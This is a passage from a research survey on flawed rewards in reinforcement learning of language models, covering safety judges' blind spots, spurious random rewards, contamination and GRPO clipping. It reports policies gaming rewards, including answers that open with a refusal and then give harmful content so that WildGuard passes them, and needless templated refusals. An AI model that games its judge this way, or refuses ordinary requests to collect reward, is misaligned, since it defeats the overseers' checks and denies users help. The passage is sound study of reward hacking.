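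### Answer keys built from the model's own mistakes

A policy can also earn rewards for mistakes without finding a trigger, if the judge happens to favour mistakes the policy already makes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against an answer key made of the model's own earlier wrong answers. They first checked the key and removed 16.4% of its entries, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right, which left 12,769 problems.

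The policy trained on this key scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong entries, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

During training, the average reward was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one, because the model already tended to give the wrong key's answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model earns rewards for answers it already favours and stops trying alternatives. Gupta and Joshi class these labels among the errors that a policy cannot exploit. That fits the gradual loss, since no single trigger worked on every problem, but it fits less well with the much higher reward.

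Human labelling errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original labels scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The closest equivalent in safety training would be a judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy about what is harmless, perhaps because both were trained on similar data.

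### Harm that safety judges pass with confidence

Lee and colleagues looked for shared errors of this kind among safety judges before training anything. They ran Jev on WildGuardTest, a set of answers with human labels, and counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.93. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. These counts leave out the 19.4% of answers on which Jev was less confident, so it may still raise some false alarms.

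Two guard classifiers made many of the same mistakes as Jev. With thresholds set so that each was unsure equally often, Llama-Guard-3 confidently passed 29 harmful answers and WildGuard 33. Llama-Guard-3 shared 15 of Jev's 30 misses and WildGuard shared 16, whereas each would share only three or four if the judges' errors were independent. Some harmful answers are evidently hard for all three judges, and a second classifier would still miss about half of the answers Jev missed. A newer version of Jev still had 29 confident misses.

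*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that other judges tended to err in the opposite direction, by flagging harmless answers, and that their errors varied with the topic, the model and the type of prompt. However, people labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, so the audit could not measure how often judges missed harmful answers overall.

### Verdicts that change with the wording of the rules

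A judge's verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are phrased. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave language models written safety rules and records of AI agents' actions, and asked whether the agents had behaved safely. They then reworded the rules, and three annotators checked samples of the rewrites to confirm that the meaning was the same. Because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, they also ran each original prompt three times to measure this baseline variation, and counted only the changes beyond it.

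Three of four inexpensive judges changed an extra 3.5% to 7.6% of their verdicts when the wording changed but the meaning did not. For the fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, the excess was too small to distinguish from zero. Rearranging the sentence structure changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, and moving the exceptions to the front of the rules changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases where only the wording differed.

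The judges did respond to changes in meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced strict rules with lenient ones, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The figures would probably be lower in ordinary use, because half of the main test cases were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the source benchmark. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed no more verdicts after rewording than it did on identical prompts. Weng and colleagues still fault it because 31% of its changes were on clear cases, but those changes look like ordinary inconsistency, since rewording did not increase the total number of changes.

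In GRPO, a judge's inconsistency on identical prompts, which affected 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts, would act much like random error. Errors caused by the wording of its instructions would not average out, because a training run normally keeps the same instructions and the judge would repeat the same mistakes at every step. Two developers who word the same rules differently could therefore train against different systematic errors. Nobody has tested this directly, since these judges rated agent records rather than supplying training rewards.

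### Training two models on Jev's scores

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a judge with a known blind spot. Each run lasted 300 steps, and each step used 32 prompts with eight answers per prompt. They ran each main reward with two random seeds.

The main condition used Jev's probabilities as scores. A second, run only on Llama, rounded the scores on harmful prompts to 0 or 1. In a third, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general model, gave a yes-or-no verdict on the answers Jev was unsure about, and in a fourth it did so on all answers to harmful prompts. A fifth kept Jev's probabilities and added a helpfulness score on the remaining prompts. The sixth replaced Jev with WildGuard.

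To track the harm that the training judge missed, Lee and colleagues had two other models label the training answers, Alibaba's guard classifier Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. These labels did not affect the rewards. The table shows the results for Llama, with the two seeds separated by a slash. Passed harm is the percentage of all answers to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe and the training judge confidently passed. It is given first for the opening 50 steps and then for the second half of training.

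| Reward on harmful prompts | HarmBench attack success (%) | Refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset (%) | Passed harm, early to late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7 | 28.7 | – |
| Jev's probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 1.48 to 0.54 / 1.74 to 1.30 |
| Jev rounded to 0 or 1 | 16.3 / 16.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 2.41 to 3.93 / 2.00 to 3.74 |
| Jev, with GPT-4o-mini when unsure | 2.3 / 9.7 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 1.58 to 2.59 / 1.65 to 2.27 |
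| GPT-4o-mini only | 6.0 / 7.7 | 29.7 / 31.5 | 1.67 to 2.71 / 2.17 to 2.60 |
| Jev's probability, plus helpfulness elsewhere | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 1.25 to 0.47 / 1.43 to 0.47 |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0 / 6.3 | 59.1 / 19.6 | 0.27 to 0.21 / 0.16 to 0.21 |

Every reward lowered attack success on HarmBench, but small differences between the rows mean little. The second run with Jev's probabilities ended at 15.3%, up from 1.3% a hundred steps earlier. That change is too large to be chance variation among 300 test requests, so the policy itself was still changing. One run with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts reached 73% at step 100 and fell to 1.7% at step 200.

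In that second run, the share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed rose from 12.5% to 32.1%. The amount of passed harm still fell, because harmful answers dropped from 13.9% of all answers to 4.0%. If Jev's errors had been random, the share it passed would have stayed about the same. The increase therefore looks like the pattern in the example of the two judges, where training removes the harm that the judge detects and leaves the rest.

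The amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs with Jev's probabilities, on both models and with or without the helpfulness score. The drop was statistically significant in seven of those runs. So within 300 steps, the policies did not learn to produce more of the harm that Jev misses. A longer run might end differently, because harm in the example also falls until the detectable kind is nearly gone.

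Rounding Jev's scores reversed the trend. The amount of passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in the two runs, significantly in both. But attack success on HarmBench fell by about 12 points in each, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have accepted this reward.

Rounding probably has this effect because it discards the judge's uncertainty. Suppose Jev gives a harmful answer a 5% chance of being harmful and a plain refusal a 0.1% chance. With probabilities, they score 0.95 and 0.999, and GRPO makes the harmful answer less likely if the group has no worse answers. Rounding gives both a 1, and when every answer in a group gets the same reward, GRPO has no training signal. This happened in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups. If Jev flags another answer in the group as harmful, GRPO reinforces the missed harmful answer exactly as much as the refusal.

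Passed harm also rose in the Llama runs that used GPT-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdicts, but not significantly, and it did not rise in the corresponding Qwen runs. Lee and colleagues later split the Llama prompts by subject in an unplanned comparison. The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and only by Qwen3Guard's labels; gpt-oss's labels showed no significant change on those prompts.

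The WildGuard runs came closest to showing a policy exploit a real safety judge. Under Qwen3Guard's labels, the share of answers that were harmful but passed by WildGuard stayed flat. Under gpt-oss's labels, it rose in both runs, and the rise was significant in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. In that run, the share of harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 9.7% to 66%. Most of the answers behind the increase began with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe.

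In the same two runs, HarmBench results improved greatly, but StrongREJECT's harm score ended higher than before training. The share of answers that gpt-oss judged harmful still fell overall, from roughly 10% to 3% in the run where the rise was significant. Training on WildGuard's scores removed most of the harm but made one kind more common.

### What people made of the passed harm

Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss can also be wrong, so Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from the end of two Llama runs that used Jev's probabilities. Sixty of these were answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for only eight of the 60 (13.3%, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 23.3%).

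When real harm becomes rare, Qwen3Guard's false alarms make up more of what it flags. Jev correctly passes those, so the share of "harm" it passes would rise even if its blind spot stayed the same. The increase under the rounded reward may also consist mostly of harmless answers. If 11% of the additional answers were harmful, the same rate as among the 18 audited answers that Qwen3Guard had labelled plainly unsafe, real harm would account for less than 0.2 points of a 1.5-point increase. But the audit did not cover the runs with rounded scores or those with WildGuard, so their true rates are unknown.

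The audit also suggests that the blind spot is real but hard to define. Ten confidently passed answers were ultimately labeled harmful, including two that Qwen3Guard had not flagged. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught the same one. But the two annotators, whose overall agreement was the kappa of 0.21 mentioned earlier, disagreed on all ten, and the harmful label came from the one designated to settle disagreements. The ten answers may contain subtle harms that judges miss, or they may be answers that reasonable people disagree about.

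GPT-4o-mini did better on the answers Jev was unsure about, catching seven of the nine harmful ones, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. Those false positives may explain why Llama refused so many more of OR-Bench's borderline requests when GPT-4o-mini handled the uncertain cases.

The study used only two seeds per condition and two fairly small models, and it updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. It also had no control run with random or shuffled scores, so it cannot show how much of the fall from 28.7% came from Jev's verdicts and how much from behaviour Llama already had.

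### Refusals that earn reward without good judgement

Some of the problems in these runs would have arisen even if Jev had made no mistakes. On general prompts, the main reward depended only on whether the model refused, so a short and unhelpful answer scored as well as a good one. Llama's answers to everyday instructions shrank from an average of 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other, and gpt-oss preferred the original model's answers in most comparisons. When the helpfulness score was added, gpt-oss preferred the trained model's answers. Gupta and Joshi distinguish wrong verdicts from badly specified criteria, and point out that a more accurate judge fixes only the wrong verdicts.

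Qwen also became far more likely to refuse. With Jev's probabilities, its attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 24.0% to about 5% in both runs, but its refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard subset rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. This happened even though the reward penalised refusals of borderline prompts throughout. Qwen apparently generalised from refusing harmful prompts to refusing harmless ones that resembled them.

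*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied needless and templated refusals as a form of reward hacking in models that answer questions about images. The simplest reward in the study was a rule that searched for phrases such as "I cannot". On risky questions, a refusal earned 3 points and an answer lost 3. On harmless questions, a refusal lost 1.5 and an answer earned 1.5. On ambiguous questions, a refusal earned 2 and an answer earned 0.5.

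A much larger model then classified whether each response gamed the reward, for example by refusing needlessly or giving a stock refusal that ignored the image. For the smallest policy, with 2 billion parameters, it flagged 42.6% of responses when all the questions were clear-cut and 48.1% when the data included ambiguous ones. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, it flagged 18.3% of responses on clear-cut questions. No human checked these rates, which also include generic answers that are not refusals.

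On ambiguous questions, the policy did what the rule rewarded. The result on clear-cut questions is harder to explain, because refusing a harmless question lost points. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the larger stakes on risky questions, but GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which removes most of the difference between a gap of 6 points and a gap of 3. A penalty of 0.01 points per word may have contributed. If all eight responses answer a harmless question, their rewards differ mainly because of length, and the same division turns those tiny differences into full-sized advantages for the shortest responses.

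Comparing each response with a reference answer reduced gaming to 25.5% for the smallest policy and 11.9% for the largest. Yao and colleagues then added a reward for mentioning things visible in the image, which they checked by matching words. Gaming rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Each increase is small for a test of 320 questions, but gaming rose at all four model sizes. A policy can earn this reward by mentioning the right objects without using them to answer the question.

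## What happened when models were trained on random and wrong rewards

A safety judge that makes mistakes still gives the policy some information about which answers are safe. A spurious reward has little, no or negative correlation with the quality it is supposed to measure, so a model that improves under one can't have learned much from the reward's verdicts. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiments of this kind, including the random-score case in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

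### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics. They used problems from DeepScaleR, a public mathematics collection, with 16 answers per problem and no drift penalty. Every reward was 0 or 1, and the runs differed in the rule for assigning a 1. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, in percentage points, from a starting score of 49.4%.

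| Reward | An answer scores 1 if | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | it matches the known solution | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches that most common answer, using only problems where that answer is wrong | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | 15.6 | 21.4 |
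| Format | it has something in the box for the final result | 22.0 | 13.8 |

With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the majority vote did about as well as the answer key. Whether the random or the format reward did better depends on when training stops, because the format run got worse in the second half while the random run kept improving. Early figures from Nathan Lambert, a co-author, in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* put format ahead, with 19.8 points to random's 15.8.

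The five rewards differ in how much information they contain about correctness. A majority vote can contain a lot, even without an answer key. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time, the most common of 64 answers is nearly always right.

The format reward is informative too, at least early in training. An answer with no readable result can't count as correct, and about 21% of the untrained model's answers to MATH-500 had none. A rule that passes the other 79% would pass every correct answer and about 58% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of roughly 0.4. Some of the flipped-score runs still produced learning with a lower J. Once every answer has a filled box, all answers in a group get the same format reward, so it produces no further learning.

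The incorrect reward should do harm because it passes only wrong answers, which makes its J negative. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why it helped instead. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward may reinforce working that is mostly sound. An answer also needs a readable result to match any label, so the incorrect reward partly acts as a format reward. The choice of problems probably mattered too, because the model's most common answer to each was already wrong, which left fewer correct answers to suppress. Zhu and Kang's cleaned-up version of such an answer key did no better than a format reward. The table shows roughly the same result at step 150, but not at step 300.

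Only the random reward contains no information, so its J is exactly zero. Training on it also raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a 1 was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, after an initial period in which accuracy fluctuated. At 0.1%, only about one group in 63 contains a 1, and the others provide no training signal. When the chance was zero, the model did not change.

Shao and colleagues attribute the benefit of random rewards to a bias in GRPO's clipping. They point out that the benefit can't come from most of the rewarded answers happening to be correct, because GRPO penalises the unrewarded answers in each group, and most of those are correct too. Other researchers dispute the clipping explanation.

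### Models and tests without the gains

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiments on nine other models and found that the large gain from random rewards was unusual. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with random rewards, but only after about 100 steps and by just 4.9 points on a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

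Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards almost never improved accuracy. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points when rewarded for correct answers, but its accuracy stayed flat or fell with the other rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained about 7 points with the correct-answer reward and with the majority-vote reward. Two published methods that need very little supervision also worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the others. One trains on a single problem with its solution, and the other trains on the model's own majority votes on the test questions.

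Shao and colleagues also trained three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. These models barely improved with any reward, even one based on correct answers, probably because their earlier training had produced most of the available gain.

The gains were also much smaller on newer questions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a harder competition with 30 questions in each year's test set, so one question is worth 3.3 points. On the 2024 set, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points to the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward added 10.3, and correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 set, which appeared after the model's release, correct answers had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which is little more than one question at most.

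### Reasoning in Python without running it

To explain why the models reacted differently, Shao and colleagues compared the answers the models gave before training. Python code appeared in 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500, although the model had no way to run it. It wrote a program and then predicted what the program would print. On a question about the distance between two points, it predicted the output to 15 decimal places and then gave the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

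Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Answers that used it were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

During training, the model used code in more of its answers, and accuracy rose with it. Under the majority-vote, format and incorrect rewards, the share of answers with code reached about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards it climbed more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. Rewarding correct answers also caused a jump in code, but its use then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words. This suggests that the model learned something from rewards for correct answers that it didn't learn from the spurious rewards.

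This correlation could arise if the model mostly writes code for problems that are easy for it. Shao and colleagues therefore changed the amount of code directly, first by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 without any training.

| Model | Answers with code, usual prompt | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, Python opening |
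|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0 | 36.8 | 8.2 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by about 70% as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards did. The same sentence cut the accuracy of both Llama models by more than half. It must do more than make models write more code, because Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92% of its answers and still lost nearly half its accuracy with the sentence added.

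Shao and colleagues then trained models by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers within 20 steps. The Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the prompt, while other models improved little. The same trigger ruined two models in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. The trigger's conditional advantage was negative for those two models but is evidently positive for Qwen2.5-Math.

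The opposite test rewarded an answer only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as you would expect if it had worked by encouraging code. The incorrect reward still helped as much as before on MATH-500, but somewhat less on AMC and AIME. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, had got worse under the plain format and incorrect rewards. When answers also had to avoid "python", it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect reward. Its few answers without code had been more accurate than the rest, so the added condition pushed it towards a better method.

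The ban on code can't be cleanly applied to random rewards, because a coin toss combined with the ban is no longer random. The evidence that random rewards work through code is therefore mostly that code use and accuracy rose together. Code also can't be the only useful habit, because a reward for avoiding heavy repetition (no string more than ten times) improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC. That reward did little for the other models or made them worse.

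### Did the models remember the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test questions. Its developers trained it on vast amounts of text from the web, where many benchmark questions appear with their solutions. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models wrote the rest word for word.

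| Test set | Questions | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Completed by Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is very hard to explain unless test questions had leaked into the training data, which is called contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama scored 1.0%.

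Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have memorised. A program generated arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. For training, they used expressions that take five or ten steps to work out, with 700 problems for training and 300 for testing at each length. The answers often have many decimal places, so a rule that demanded an exact match would almost never give a 1. They gave partial credit instead:

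$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|x-y|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|x-y|}{|y|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $x$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the correct answer and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8,586.5 scores about 0.75 when the correct answer is 8,586.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and incorrect rewards made training unstable. Any gains they produced on five-step problems were small and faded on ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues attributed these gains to the model learning the answer format. Performance collapsed under an inverted reward, which gave correct answers 0 and wrong answers 1.

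Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination rather than mathematical ability explains the gains on MATH-500. But their arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. Random rewards may fail on them because the model has no memorised answers to retrieve, or because it has no underused method that helps with long decimal calculations. The two AIME sets are a better comparison because they come from the same competition a year apart. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete six of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 questions, and most of the benefit of spurious rewards disappeared on the 2025 set. This supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion, but the evidence is weak because each set has only 30 questions.

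They also measured how much the model's answers overlapped before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic. They take this difference as a sign that training retrieved memorised answers. But correct rewards produced a similar difference (0.56 and 0.19), so most of it comes from the choice of test.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) then looks for the layers of the network that retrieve memorised answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes contamination more than it tests for it.

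The memorisation and code-reasoning explanations may both trace back to the same training data. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on well-known problems with changed numbers, but stopped using code on the same problems retold as a different story. Lambert suspects that Alibaba trained the model on near-copies of MATH questions with different numbers. Such training would have led the model to memorise a method for each familiar type of question, and often the wording too.

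### Starting scores that were too low

Part of the gain may have been available without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than Alibaba's releases or standardised evaluations did. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation. Some of Alibaba's scores came from prompts with worked examples, which makes the comparison uneven. But as the three researchers point out, a method meant to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than a better prompt does.

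Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations that base models had not learned to follow. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well before training as it did after training with the template, so they attribute much of the apparent gain to the model adapting to the layout.

Shao and colleagues' own tests of different prompts support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its default prompt, between 55.8% and 63.2% with three others, and 68.8% with meaningless Latin filler text before each question. Training with random rewards raised its score to 70.8%, only two points above the filler text result. Training with rewards for correct answers raised it to 78.5%, well above the score with any of these prompts.

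### Gains on other models and new problems

If contamination of Qwen2.5 were the whole explanation, random rewards should fail on other models and on new problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. In one run, the Llama model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply.

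These results show that the effect extends beyond Qwen2.5-Math, but they do not rule out contamination. Chen, Li and colleagues say that their Llama model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, and QwQ comes from the same Alibaba team as Qwen. They also argue against contamination on the grounds that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, did not achieve similar gains. Shao and colleagues, however, found that this model did improve, but more slowly.

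In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its original training, on newly generated synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs with random rewards. Four of those runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

The model can't have memorised answers to problems that did not exist when its developers trained it. It may still have been familiar with the type of problem, because this version came from a late stage of training that used task-focused data. The results also varied widely across twelve versions from that stage, from an average loss of 11.8 points to an average gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

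### Where the disagreement stands

Nobody in this debate disputes the original measurement. Wu and colleagues reproduced it with the same set-up. Random and incorrect rewards again raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score or lowered it. Both groups recommend testing any new training method on several model families.

They have also come closer to agreeing on what the gains mean. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends training runs with spurious rewards as a routine control.

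Researchers still disagree about whether the training brings out memorised solutions, a general method such as code reasoning, or just the expected answer format. The evidence for each comes from different models and tests, and all three could contribute to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain. *Mirage or Method?* proposes more broadly that such effects depend on whether the model can already solve the task within a few attempts.

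It is also unclear whether random rewards tend to help or mainly make the outcome less predictable. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower a model's reasoning score considerably under GRPO and PPO, while performance stayed flat under simpler algorithms. Studies often report only a single improved run, which isn't enough to tell a reliable benefit from chance.

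## Why a random reward can change a model at all

Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, even though a random reward favours no answer over any other and so should leave average performance unchanged. Contamination may explain why the model had so much to recover, but not why random rewards led it to recover anything. Researchers disagree about whether GRPO itself adds a systematic bias or whether random rewards just change the model at random, with some runs happening to end up better.

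### The average push is zero

Suppose each of $G$ answers gets its score from a coin that gives a 1 with some fixed probability. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages in a group always sum to zero. The coin treats all the answers alike, so every answer has the same expected advantage, and $G$ equal numbers that sum to zero must all be zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad G\,\mathbb{E}[A_i]=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[A_i]=0$$

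Leaving aside clipping and the adjustment for answer length, one update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

where $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the direction that makes answer $o_i$ more likely. The tosses are independent of the answers, so $\hat g$ averages zero over the tosses whatever the policy wrote. Dividing by the standard deviation changes nothing, because that also treats all the answers alike. As Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out, the training curve should therefore be flat when averaged over seeds.

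This holds even for a model whose answers are mostly right. Suppose six of eight answers are right and the coin comes up heads four times. On average, three right answers and one wrong one get an advantage of +1, and the same mix gets −1, so the right answers gain nothing overall.

The same would be true if GRPO did not subtract the mean. If a policy gives a right answer with probability 0.75 and a wrong one with probability 0.25, rewarding the right answer raises its log-odds in proportion to 0.25, and rewarding the wrong one lowers them in proportion to 0.75. The right answer comes up three times as often, but each reward moves its log-odds a third as far, so the two effects cancel. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards favour likely responses because those get more of the chance rewards,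 but likely responses also get more of the chance penalties.

An average push of zero does not mean that nothing changes. Individual runs can still drift a long way in either direction. Average behaviour can shift as well, because probabilities do not change in a straight line with the parameters. For a smooth measure of behaviour $f$, a learning rate $\eta$ and updates with covariance $C$, Mao and colleagues give the approximate average change after one update as

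$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta f]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H C)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. Suppose a policy picks one of two options with probability 0.80, which is a log-odds of 1.39. A step of one unit up takes the probability to 0.92 and an equal step down takes it to 0.60, for an average of 0.76. Random steps alone make this policy less decided. In a real model the effect can have either sign, so the formula does not predict that accuracy will rise.

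### How clipping could favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues investigated whether clipping could explain why random rewards change a model. In their runs, the policy generated 1,024 answers at a time (16 for each of 64 prompts), and GRPO then made eight updates with 128 answers each, so clipping could take effect from the second update.

Their limit was 0.2. The table shows which pushes on a token remain after clipping when the rewards are random.

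| New probability divided by old | Push if the answer's advantage is positive | Push if it is negative | Average over coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

Clipping therefore pulls each token's probability back towards its value when the policy generated the answers. This clipping bias exists even though the rewards contain no information.

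The effect of clipping depends on a token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 would need to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. The same is true of any token above 0.833. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the upper limit is 0.024, so a rise of less than half a percentage point is enough to trigger the downward push. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping keeps rare tokens from becoming much more likely and concentrates the policy on outputs that were already likely.

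A rare token also gets an upward push if its probability falls below 0.016, so the example does not show whether rare tokens lose probability overall. But the upper limit is slightly closer on a logarithmic scale (0.18 away, versus 0.22 for the lower limit). A token whose log-probability moves up and down evenly will therefore hit the upper limit more often, which supports their conclusion.

The idea came from work with correct rewards. Interconnects quotes the developers of an earlier training method, who found that the upper limit made likely tokens much easier to strengthen than unlikely ones. They raised the limit to encourage more varied answers.

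On this account, clipping narrows every model toward its usual habits, which only helps if those habits are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in code was a good one, but OLMo2-7B-SFT's frequent use of code was not.

### Runs with clipping removed

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping. They either deleted it from the code, put all 1,024 answers into a single update, or collected answers to only eight prompts at a time so that one update used them all. Over 650 steps, the run with clipping used more code and gained about 21 points, while the runs without it did neither. The policy's average probability for the tokens in its training answers also rose with clipping but stayed about level without it.

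Repeating the runs with different random seeds gave less clear results. Accuracy improved consistently with clipping and did not improve meaningfully on average without it, but the runs with the clipping code deleted varied widely, and some reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch varied little, but this may be because they made only an eighth as many updates.

These results suggest that clipping makes gains more reliable, though some runs improve without it. Shao and colleagues first called the clipping account a conjecture and said the exact mechanism was unclear. Their 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

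Mao and colleagues also saw gains with little or no clipping. They made one update per group of answers, so clipping should almost never have occurred. In their newer experiments, only 1,057 of 434,000 steps (0.24%) contained any token outside the clipping limits. In an earlier set of 55 runs, no step contained one, and some of those runs still improved.

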